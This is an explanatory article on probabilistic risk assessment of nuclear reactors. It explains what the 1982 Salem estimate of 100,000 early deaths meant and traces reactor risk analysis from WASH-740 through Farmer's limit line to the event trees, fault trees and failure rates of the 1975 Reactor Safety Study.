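# Probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants: how fatality estimates such as the 100,000-death figure are built and what their uncertainty ranges mean

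## What a reactor risk estimate states

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a nuclear plant would suffer an accident of a given size and how much harm that accident would do. American engineers first applied it in full to commercial reactors between 1972 and 1975, and the US regulator now relies on it in much of its work. In November 1982 the press reported that an accident at the Salem site in New Jersey could cause about 100,000 early deaths. The figure came from the raw output of a computer code at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, and campaign groups such as WISE International went on quoting it. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know what kind of death it refers to, which accident the analysts assumed, and how often they thought such an accident would happen.

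### How a reactor can harm people outside the fence

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are radioactive and build up inside the fuel rods while the reactor runs. They include iodine, cesium, strontium and the gases krypton and xenon. Some decay to stable forms within minutes or hours, while others take years. The danger comes from this radioactive material. A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon because only 3 to 5 percent of its fuel is uranium-235, the form a weapon needs.

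A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Its output drops very quickly to a few percent of the operating level, then declines slowly as the fission products decay. Engineers call this remaining output decay heat. For a large reactor with a thermal output of 3,412 megawatts, one percent is still 34 megawatts, which water has to carry away. If the cooling fails, the fuel heats up towards its melting point of about 5,000 °F (2,760 °C).

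Core damage occurs when the fuel overheats and fission products escape from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of commercial plants, identified two broad ways this can happen. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve breaks, the pressurised water flashes to steam and blows out, and the emergency cooling system then fails as well. In a transient, a more ordinary event, such as a loss of power from the grid, forces the reactor to shut down, and the systems that should remove the decay heat then all fail. Failure of the shutdown system itself can also lead to a melted core.

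Radioactive material that escapes the reactor is still inside the containment, an almost leaktight building. While the containment holds, much of the airborne material settles on surfaces inside, and sprays, water pools and filters remove more. The 1975 team assumed that every containment would eventually fail once the core had melted, so the size of the release depended heavily on how it failed. If the molten fuel melts through the concrete floor, the soil traps most of the radioactivity. If pressure or flying debris breaks the building open, which the team thought less likely, far more can escape into the air.

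The Salem figure assumes a release of that worst sort. Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes it as a core meltdown in which all the engineered safety features fail at once and the containment is breached. The NRC's staff had labelled this release SST1, the largest of five standard cases. The congressional subcommittee that made the numbers public included the condition in the title it gave them, which ends with the words "Conditional on an 'SST1' Release" (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019).

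### Three questions

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the definition of risk that most practitioners now start from. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a table in which each line lists a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x). The risk is the whole table, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, with i running from 1 to N. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history of the 1975 study with that document number, reports that the NRC uses the same three questions as its working definition of risk.

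The 100,000 deaths are a consequence (x). A risk estimate also states the accident scenario (s) that would cause those deaths and the probability (p) of that scenario.

Risk is also commonly defined more simply, as probability times consequence. Robert Bernero, then head of risk analysis at the NRC, used this definition in his foreword to *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development*, by Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues (1982), the Sandia study for which the code had run. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. An accident that kills one person every thousand years and another that kills a thousand people every million years both average 0.001 deaths a year, but few people would call them the same risk, and an emergency planner would prepare for them differently. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a current engineering textbook page, treats the product as one useful measure and the set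 of triplets as the more general idea. That seems right, because one can compute the product from the table but not the reverse.

The first question is the weak spot because the list of scenarios is finite, but a plant may have infinitely many ways to fail. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding one more line to cover every scenario nobody has thought of, and estimating its frequency from the fact that none of them has happened yet. This is logical, but the evidence is thin. The 1975 team could point to about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a core melting. If the true frequency had been one melt in 67 reactor-years, about 300 times what the team calculated, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record was therefore too short to support an estimate for the extra line by itself, and the estimate would also have to rely on judgement.

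### Three levels

Analysts fill in the table in stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public explainer, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes three levels of analysis. Each level after the first uses the results of the one before.

A Level 1 PRA begins with initiating events, the faults or outside events that disrupt the plant's operation. For each one, analysts trace the sequences that could follow, depending on which safety systems work and what operators do. They add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

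Level 2 starts from the damaged core and examines the containment. Analysts assess, for example, whether steam generator tubes rupture and whether the core debris lies in a shape that water can still cool. The result is a set of possible releases, each with a frequency and a source term, meaning the amount, kind, timing and energy of the radioactive material that escapes.

Analysts estimate harm to people only at Level 3. They model the plume's path over the surrounding land and use the wind, rain, population and evacuation routes there to estimate radiation doses, injuries, deaths and contamination.

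Many assessments stop before estimating deaths. Nuclear News' *Helping to solve the puzzle* (2021) reports that a traditional plant PRA typically ends with the combinations of failures that lead to core damage or to a large early release. The Sandia study, by contrast, was almost entirely a Level 3 calculation. The NRC's staff prescribed the releases, and Aldrich and his colleagues calculated what each would do at 91 American sites, assuming the same 1,120-megawatt reactor at every one. Because they took the release as given, their death figures don't account for how likely it is. The NRC's staff supplied that likelihood separately, as a typical value of about one SST1 release in 100,000 reactor-years.

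### What the numbers count

Accident frequencies are normally given per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The 1975 team estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of a hundred reactors, that is one core melt every 200 years on average, though one could happen sooner. Over 30 years the fleet would run for 3,000 reactor-years, with 0.15 expected core melts. The probability of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 percent. These calculations hold only if the reactors remain similar. The team refused to scale its result up to the thousand reactors that some people then expected by 2000, because later designs would differ.

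Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is something one could count, at least in a thought experiment in which the plant runs for millions of years, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence. They defined its scale by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.632 to an event is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to a range of frequencies, for instance by being 90 percent confident that core melts occur less often than once in 5,000 reactor-years.

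The most important distinction for the Salem figure is between the deaths a given accident would cause and the deaths expected per year. The 100,000 deaths are the consequence of an accident in very particular weather. In its letter, Sandia National Laboratories multiplied the frequency of the release, one in 100,000 years of operation, by a one in 10,000 chance of the most unfavourable weather, which gives about once in a billion years for a given plant. Multiplying 100,000 deaths by that frequency gives 0.0001 deaths a year. A full yearly toll would also have to include all the lesser accidents, which are far more frequent. A county planning an evacuation needs to know what a release would do, while a government comparing sources of electricity will also want the yearly toll. Bernero advised that the absolute numbers "should only be quoted with the associated probabilities".

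"Early" also has a technical meaning. Aldrich and colleagues defined early deaths as those within one year of exposure, mostly from bone marrow damage. WISE International gives the period as nine years, which does not match the Sandia definition. Aldrich and colleagues assumed that half of the people who received a marrow dose of 510 rads (an old unit of absorbed radiation) would die within 60 days, given supportive medical care. Latent cancer deaths come years or decades later and are calculated from doses that may have caused no symptoms at the time. The table that newspapers printed in 1982, reprinted in NIRS's *Impact of a Meltdown at Nuclear Plant*, had separate columns for early and cancer deaths. For Salem, WISE International gives up to 40,000 cancer deaths in addition to the 100,000 early ones.

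Early deaths from a reactor accident would be obvious, but doctors could not distinguish most of the latent cancer deaths from those that would have happened anyway. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study estimates 170 extra cancer deaths a year among ten million exposed people, who would normally have 17,000.

The printed columns also carried the word "peak". Sandia's code ran the same release through many sequences of recorded weather. The mean is the average result over all of them, and the peak is the largest result from any single one. For early deaths, the peak usually comes from rain that washes the plume down onto a town. With the SST1 release, early deaths extended less than five miles from the plant on average and up to about 25 miles in the most extreme case. A circle with a 25-mile radius has 25 times the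 area of one with a five-mile radius. If a city is some distance from the plant, deaths there may add very little to the mean but account for nearly all of the peak.

### Reading an exceedance curve

Because no single number can carry all this, analysts draw a curve. An exceedance curve gives, for each number of deaths, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. Kaplan and Garrick explain how to build one. Sort the scenarios by damage, start with the worst, and add up the frequencies while moving towards the mildest. The 1975 study supplies three points, all for early deaths:

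| Early deaths, at least | Frequency per reactor-year | Accidents in a billion reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3 million | about 333 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

Each row counts accidents that kill at least the stated number of people, so the ten accidents in the bottom row are also among the 100 in the middle row and the 333 in the top row. Subtracting gives about 233 accidents that kill between 10 and 99 people, 90 that kill between 100 and 999, and ten that kill 1,000 or more. The same billion reactor-years would include 50,000 core melts. On these estimates, roughly one core melt in 150 kills ten or more people within the first year, and one in 5,000 kills 1,000 or more. Estimating deaths from a core damage frequency therefore requires the other two levels of analysis.

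The curve also gives a rough estimate of early deaths per year. The total over a billion reactor-years would be about 21,000 if each accident killed the smallest number in its band, and about 146,000 if each killed the largest, capped at the study's maximum of 3,300. For a hundred reactors, that averages one early death every 70 to 470 years, leaving out accidents that kill fewer than ten. On the lower count, the ten largest accidents cause nearly half of those deaths, which the average does not show.

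The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave its maximum of 3,300 deaths a frequency of about one in a billion, the same frequency Sandia gave its 1982 peak values. The Salem peak is thirty times larger, but the two figures should not be plotted on the same curve, because the 1975 numbers average over many reactor sites and the Salem peak describes one site in its worst weather.

A single curve shows chance variation, the differences between accidents that would remain even if the analysts knew every frequency exactly, such as whether the wind blows towards the city or out to sea. It leaves out uncertainty of knowledge, which is doubt about the frequencies themselves and about the model that converts a release into deaths. Aven (2010) distinguishes between chances, which are relative frequencies that nobody knows exactly, and the subjective probabilities analysts use to express their doubt about them.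 Kaplan and Garrick illustrate how risk depends on what the observer knows with a case from Los Angeles, where somebody had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. More evidence can reduce this kind of doubt, but no study of past weather can determine which way the wind will blow on the day of an accident. To represent the doubt, Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence that the true curve lies no higher. The 1975 team used rough factors instead, including a factor of five either way on its frequencies, so its estimate of one in 100 million for a thousand deaths could be anything from one in 20 million to one in 500 million.

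## 1957 to 1967: worst-case death estimates without calculated probabilities

The first American estimates of deaths from a reactor accident included no calculated accident frequencies, so they could not carry an uncertainty range like the factor of five that the 1975 team gave for its frequencies. A problem with insurance prompted these early estimates, which came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until 1975.

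### Why Congress wanted a worst case

By May 1956 American insurance companies had formed three pools that together could offer about $60 million to $65 million of coverage per nuclear plant. Mazuzan, in *Controlling the Atom*, reports that no other American industry had ever had more than $15 million, but the electricity companies still thought the amount was too small. At a closed seminar that March, a Consolidated Edison representative said his company would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other companies said they would not start building.

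The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the group of senators and representatives that oversaw the AEC, hosted the seminar. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was named after two committee members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson. Under the act, the government took on liability beyond what private insurers would cover. While the bill was pending, the committee asked the AEC how much damage an accident could do.

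Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York did the work, which came out in March 1957 as the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. Most people call it by its document number, WASH-740. The laboratory's scientists took a reactor with a thermal output of 500 megawatts, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city. In their worst case the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, the emergency cooling and the containment both failed, and half of the fission products escaped into the air. They calculated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, more than a hundred times what the insurers could cover. (The maximum of 3,300 early deaths in the 1975 study is close to this only by coincidence, since that team assumed much larger reactors and a different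 release.)

The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident, and their answers ran from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor-year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) puts the AEC's position at around one in a million. The report stated that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. If every such accident killed 3,400 people, a fleet of a hundred reactors would average 3.4 deaths a year at the highest of the polled probabilities and one death in about 3,000 years at the lowest.

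Safety experts had wanted for years to judge the likelihood of a reactor disaster by more than opinion. In 1950 the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee, worried about the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington state, said it would be reassured if someone could show that the probability of a disaster was only one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to produce such estimates but had too little operating experience and computing power.

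### The update of 1964 and 1965

The Price-Anderson Act needed an extension within a decade, and in 1964 the Joint Committee asked for new figures. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) traces the request to what seems to have been an offhand question from committee member Chet Holifield. Brookhaven took the job in July and said it would try to finish in three months. Some members of the AEC's steering committee expected less alarming results because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since 1957 and had added new safety equipment.

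Kenneth Downes, who directed both the 1957 study and its update, did not think the update could take the new safety equipment into account. He had been told to find the worst imaginable accident, which he took to mean the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". Nobody could prove that the safety equipment would work, so his team assumed that all the safety systems failed. They also assumed a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, a core that melted and dropped to the bottom of its steel vessel, and a large hole in the containment.

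| | 1957 report | 1964–65 working estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, electrical output | 100 to 200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths, at most | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Property damage, at most | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Contaminated land | up to 390,000 km² | 10,000 to 100,000 km² |

Estimated deaths rose thirteenfold and damage less than threefold, while the contaminated area fell. The area depends on how much radioactivity counts as contamination, so it probably fell because the threshold changed, not because the accident was milder. At a meeting in December 1964, the Brookhaven scientists said the worst consequences would be 40 to 100 times those estimated in 1957, which fits none of the rows. The 45,000 deaths should carry less weight than a published result. The team dropped its death and injury figures early on, partly because it considered them doubtful and partly because they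 were certain to provoke an emotional reaction.

Either assumption about the containment posed a problem for the AEC. If Brookhaven assumed the containment worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might see no need for the insurance law. If it assumed the containment failed, opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, could quote a frightening official figure. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the division that promoted civilian reactors, suggested studying instead "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards", but the steering committee never seriously considered the idea.

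Clifford Beck, who chaired the committee, hoped to balance the consequences with a low probability. He hired the Planning Research Corporation to analyze 1,500 reactor-years of American experience with various types of reactors. The company concluded with 95 percent confidence that a catastrophe would occur no more than once in 500 reactor-years. At that limit, a thousand reactors would have two catastrophes a year. The limit reflects the length of the record, as with the 200 reactor-years in the 1975 study. The company's analysts believed that the real frequency was lower, but they could not show this with their data.

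A second estimate combined expert judgement, some failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems. Wellock gives its results as between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion per reactor-year. Even at the higher probability, a reactor would average only one accident in 100 million years. The first estimate is only an upper limit, so the two are consistent, but the true value could lie almost anywhere below that limit. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

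By January 1965 Brookhaven had a draft that gave no figures for the damage. It acknowledged that the damage would be no less than estimated in 1957 and "conceivably" substantially greater, wording that Walker considers so understated as to be misleading. The nuclear industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, urged the AEC to send Congress only a short statement. The commissioners leaned the same way in March, though Commissioner John Palfrey changed his mind and argued for publication. The AEC did not publish the results. It later turned down requests for them from anti-nuclear groups and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, promising Gravel an entirely new study instead. The working papers became public in 1973.

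### Licensing without frequencies

Brookhaven studied accidents in which everything failed, but the AEC licensed reactors on the assumption that the most important barriers would hold. An applicant analysed a fixed list of design-basis accidents, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, and showed that the plant could withstand each one. The calculations used deliberately pessimistic values to leave a safety margin. Designers also provided successive layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that the failure of one layer would not by itself harm the public.

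A proposed site had to pass a test based on the "maximum credible accident". According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, analysts generally assumed that much of the core melted and released fission products into the containment, which stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. Under the siting guide that the Commission inherited, a person who stayed at the outer edge of a thinly populated zone around the plant while the whole cloud passed could receive at most 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. The rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm, and for gamma rays it is about equal to the rad. The whole-body limit was therefore about a twentieth of the marrow dose that Aldrich and colleagues later expected to kill half of those exposed.

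The same core melt could thus produce a dose that few people would notice or kill 3,400 people, depending mainly on whether the containment held. The AEC knew that its list of postulated accidents left out the worst cases. Partly for that reason, it also required the nearest large town to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the edge of the thinly populated zone. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission document on the criteria describes these worse accidents as "conceivable, although highly improbable". The rule gave cities some extra protection, but the AEC did not base it on any calculation of how often such accidents would happen.

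The method also did not show how often several layers would fail together. Suppose a plant has three layers, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But a fire or a manufacturing defect might disable all three at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If that happens once in 10,000 times, the combined failure is about a hundred times more frequent, and a fourth layer with the same defect would hardly help. Wellock mentions a West German case in which one defect disabled the relays that should have shut a reactor down.

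In 1966, while reviewing two large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core might have enough energy to melt through its vessel and then breach the containment. The core and the containment were therefore less independent than they had assumed. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke about the molten mass going all the way to China. Some advisers wanted stronger containments and a greater variety of safety systems. General Electric wanted emergency cooling with enough backups to prevent the core from melting, and an AEC task force endorsed this approach.

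The AEC changed its design rules accordingly. A 1965 draft required the containment to survive even a complete failure of the emergency cooling, but the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the industry could no longer argue that even the worst accident would release nothing because the containment would hold. It now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about, and the AEC had no reliable way of calculating the probability.

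### Farmer's limit line

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, thought it arbitrary to divide accidents into credible ones, which a plant had to withstand, and incredible ones, which designers could ignore. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in 1967, he proposed judging every accident by both its frequency and the size of its release. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe his method in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. Farmer measured the release in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, which escapes easily from damaged fuel. He plotted frequency against release on a graph with logarithmic scales and drew a sloping line. Only accidents below the line were acceptable. He also suggested an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year.

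The line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer, and one a hundred times larger had to be a thousand times rarer. To see how it sorts accidents, suppose for illustration that the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 reactor-years. The highest acceptable frequency for a release of C curies is then

f(C) = 0.001 × (C / 1,000)^(−1.5) per reactor-year.

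For example, analysts might expect two accidents equally often, once in 100,000 reactor-years. The first releases 10,000 curies, which the line allows once in about 32,000 reactor-years. This accident happens about a third as often as the line allows, so it lies below the line. The second releases 100,000 curies, which the line allows only once in a million reactor-years. It is ten times too frequent and lies above the line, so the designer has to make it rarer or reduce the release.

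A slope of −1 would have kept frequency times release constant along the line. Farmer made his line steeper because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones with the same total harm. In the example, accidents on the line at 1,000 curies release an average of one curie a year, and those at 100,000 curies release only a tenth of a curie a year. Later British papers returned to a slope of −1, which removes the extra penalty for large accidents.

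Farmer's line had two weaknesses as a limit. It applied to accidents one at a time, so an analyst could bring an unacceptable accident under the line by dividing it into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent. Later British work grouped accidents of similar size to prevent this. The line also measured the curies released, not the harm done, and the same release would do far more harm near a city than in open country. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that met Farmer's limit, and suggested that it would be negligible. At the 1967 symposium, Adams and Stone, two engineers from Britain's electricity board, had also preferred to limit the risk to an individual. They argued that total casualties were too uncertain to help in choosing a site, because the size and conditions of the release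 mattered far more than the location.

Farmer's rule required accident frequencies, but an accident allowed only once in a million reactor-years is too rare to count. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the frequency was no higher, engineers would need three million reactor-years without such an accident, and the Planning Research Corporation had found 1,500. They would have to calculate the frequency from smaller failures that did occur, such as those of pumps, valves and switches. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, did not think anyone could yet do this reliably. Wellock quotes his reasons: analysts could not be sure that they had considered every way a plant might fail, that their model matched how plants would really fail, or that they had enough data on how often parts broke down.

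## 1972 to 1975: event trees, fault trees and the frequency of core damage

In the summer of 1972 the AEC set out to calculate the frequencies that Hanauer thought nobody could yet calculate reliably. It appointed Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the Reactor Safety Study, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, managed it from day to day. The study took three years and cost about $4 million. The team sent out a draft for comment in August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the study from the AEC in January 1975, published the final version that October as WASH-1400.

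The AEC did not expect much precision, and acknowledged in its instructions to Rasmussen that engineers probably knew too little for a complete analysis of rare accidents. Earlier predictions of how often engineered systems would fail had usually been implausibly low. Rasmussen's team thought this was because analysts had counted only hardware faults, relied on poor data and overlooked failures with a shared cause. The team therefore spent much of its effort on human error, maintenance and dependence between failures.

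The team studied two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia was a 788-megawatt pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to separate steam generators. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania was a 1,065-megawatt boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating. The team then applied its results to a fleet of 100 reactors, arguing that this would overstate the risk because newer plants had to meet stricter design rules. But some of the weaknesses it found at Surry came from details of that plant's layout, and another plant might have different weaknesses instead.

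### Event trees

The analysis began with a list of initiating events. For Surry these included pipe breaks of three sizes, a rupture of the reactor vessel, and transients such as a loss of grid power. The team expected a large pipe break once in 10,000 reactor-years and about ten transients every year.

The team had planned to rely on fault trees throughout, but found them badly suited to tracing an accident through many interacting systems. It borrowed the event tree from business, where managers drew similar diagrams to show the possible results of a decision. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches at each system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure.

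In a simplified example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, a large pipe breaks. The outcome then depends on electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Each of the four either works or fails, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sequences, but many are impossible. Without electricity none of the other systems can work, so the eight sequences that begin with a power failure reduce to one. If the cooling fails, the core melts and eventually breaches the containment, so there is no need to consider whether the containment holds, and seven sequences remain in all.

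Pruning of this kind made the full study manageable. The event trees for Surry contained about 130,000 conceivable sequences, and the engineers eliminated all but about 650 as physically meaningless. They then grouped sequences that would release similar amounts of radioactive material and dropped those too rare to affect the total for their group, which left 78 sequences.

The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path:

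f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(first system fails | initiating event) × P(second system fails | initiating event and first failure) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability must account for everything that has already failed, which earlier analysts often got wrong. Success branches have probabilities close to one, so analysts usually leave them out of the product.

An event tree with two branches cannot represent partial success. The team counted a system that delivered too little water as having failed completely and any serious core damage as a total melt, and both simplifications raise the estimate.

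### Fault trees and the smallest sets of failures

Most of the failure probabilities in an event tree come from fault trees. To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backwards through its possible causes to failures common enough to have been recorded.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study illustrates this with the electricity supply to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current to drive the equipment and direct current for the controls that switch it on. The supply fails if either is lost, so the analyst joins the two failures with an OR gate and adds their probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. It is lost only if both sources fail, so the analyst joins those failures with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their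 probabilities.

The analyst continues down to valves, relays, wires and human errors. A typical tree in the study had about 300 basic causes and 1,000 gates, and about 30,000 combinations of component failures would disable the system. Because there are so many, analysts look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures sufficient to disable the system.

For example, suppose two diesel generators depend on the same cooling-water pump. Let G stand for loss of the grid, A and B for faults in each generator, and W for failure of the pump. The plant loses alternating current if G happens together with (A or W) and (B or W). In the algebra of fault trees, where multiplication means "and" and addition means "or", this becomes

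G × (A + W) × (B + W) = G × (A × B + W).

The minimal cut sets are {G, A, B} and {G, W}. The set {G, A, W} would also disable the supply, but it is not minimal because G and W are enough without A. An analyst who calculated each generator's failure probability separately and multiplied the two would miss the importance of the pump. The algebra accounts for this automatically, as long as the pump appears in both branches of the tree.

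### Failure rates, tests and human error

The next step is to estimate the probability of each basic cause. A few hundred reactor-years of experience provided too little data for most components, so the team also used records from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. It raised the failure rates for equipment that would have to work in hot steam and radiation. For a typical component, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer drew a value at random from each range, calculated the result and repeated the process many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. This gave a range for each system and sequence. However, a review group appointed by the NRC concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

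A standby machine can break without anybody noticing until the next test. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test the machine every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The probability that the machine is broken when the plant needs it is therefore about λT/2. For a diesel generator with λ = 0.00003 and a test every 720 hours, about once a month, that is 0.011. If testing and maintenance also take the generator out of service for one hour a week, that adds 1/168, or 0.006. If the probability that it starts and then breaks down is 0.003, the total probability of failure is about 0.02.

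At Surry, two one-way valves in series kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of emergency pipework built for 600. If one valve stuck open, no routine test would reveal it to the operators. If the other then ruptured, the pipework would almost certainly burst outside the containment, giving radioactive material a direct path to the air. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at about four in a million reactor-years, and found that testing each valve monthly would cut that frequency by a factor of about 20. This finding was useful even without a precise estimate of the absolute frequency.

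Human error mattered more than many hardware faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures give an operator working without a backup about a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open a manual valve, compared with about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fault in the valve leaves it closed. In Surry's low-pressure emergency injection system, human error accounted for 60 percent of the failure probability and hardware faults for 16 percent.

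The team estimated the probability of such errors with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues had developed at Sandia. The analyst divides a task into steps, such as reading an instrument, choosing a switch and turning it, and gives each step a basic error probability. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, time pressure and poor labelling, and for any chance that somebody will notice and correct the mistake.

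A second person's check reduces errors less than multiplying the two people's error rates would suggest. Suppose an operator leaves a valve closed with probability 0.01, and a colleague who checks the work would make the same mistake with probability 0.01 if working alone. If the two errors were independent, both people would miss the valve once in 10,000 times. But the colleague may trust the operator or misread the same label. The later THERP handbook gives the probability that the second person also errs, under what it calls moderate dependence, as (1 + 6p)/7, where p is that person's error probability when working alone. With p = 0.01 this is 0.15, so both miss the valve about 15 times in 10,000. The formula is a convention based on judgement, and the choice between "low", "moderate" and "high" dependence can change the answer more than the basic error rate does.

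### An illustrative example: loss of grid power

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can supply the safety systems, and each fails with probability 0.02. If both fail, there is a 0.1 probability that nobody restores power before the core is damaged.

The event tree has one path to core damage. If the generators fail independently, its frequency is

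0.03 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000012 per year,

or about once in 830,000 years.

Now suppose that 5 percent of generator failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or the same mistake by a maintenance crew. The beta-factor model represents this with a single number, β, the fraction of a component's failures that are shared. Here β = 0.05. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which leaves 0.019 for each generator's own faults. The probability that both fail becomes

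0.001 + 0.019 × 0.019 = 0.00136,

and the core damage frequency becomes 0.03 × 0.00136 × 0.1, or about 0.0000041 per year. That is once in about 245,000 years, more than three times as often as before, although each generator is exactly as reliable as it was.

The difference is much larger if the owner adds a third generator.

| | Core damage per million reactor-years, all failures independent | Core damage per million reactor-years, 5 percent of failures shared |
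|---|---|---|
| Two generators | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Three generators | 0.024 | 3.0 |

If the generators fail independently, the third makes core damage 50 times rarer. If they can also fail from a shared cause, the third removes only about a quarter of the risk, because a shared failure disables all three. An owner would do better to buy a generator of a different make with a separate fuel supply.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

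The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study used real records in the corresponding calculation for Surry. The team expected the plant to lose grid power 0.2 times per reactor-year. This would disable its normal means of removing heat, leaving the auxiliary feedwater system, which pumps water into the steam generators. The team estimated a probability of 0.00015 that this system would fail and a probability of 0.2 that grid power would stay out for more than about an hour. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or six core melts per million reactor-years.

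With the grid working, the feedwater system's failure probability was 0.00004. Without the grid it was nearly four times as high, because some of the pumps depended on the emergency diesels and Surry's two reactors shared one of those diesels, which could serve only one reactor in a blackout. An analyst who used the probability for a working grid would have underestimated the likelihood of this sequence by the same factor.

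Pipe breaks contributed more:

| Initiating event at Surry | Frequency per reactor-year | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break (hole over 6 inches across) | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Medium pipe break (2 to 6 inches) | 3 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Small pipe break (½ to 2 inches) | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Failure of both one-way valves | 4 in a million | 4 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

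In the calculation, small breaks caused about seven times as many core melts as the break of a large coolant pipe, the accident on which licensing reviews had concentrated. Small breaks were ten times more frequent, and the high-pressure pumps needed to handle them were not much more reliable than the low-pressure pumps needed for a large break.

Transients and lesser sequences bring the total for Surry to about 60 core melts per million reactor-years. At Peach Bottom, pipe breaks contributed little to the risk of core melt. The reactor would have to shut down and remove its decay heat around ten times a year. Each time, the team put the probability that the heat removal systems would fail at 1.6 in a million, and the probability that the reactor would not shut down quickly enough at 1.2 in a million. At ten times a year, these add up to about 28 core melts per million reactor-years. The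 published estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 50 per million, lies between the two plants' results.

### When there are few failures to count

Most of the inputs describe rare events, so analysts have to combine limited evidence from several sources. Pooling the records of many plants gives more failures to count, but it assumes that the plants are alike. The pooled failure rate for diesel generators, for example, would be too low for an operator that maintains them badly and too high for a careful one.

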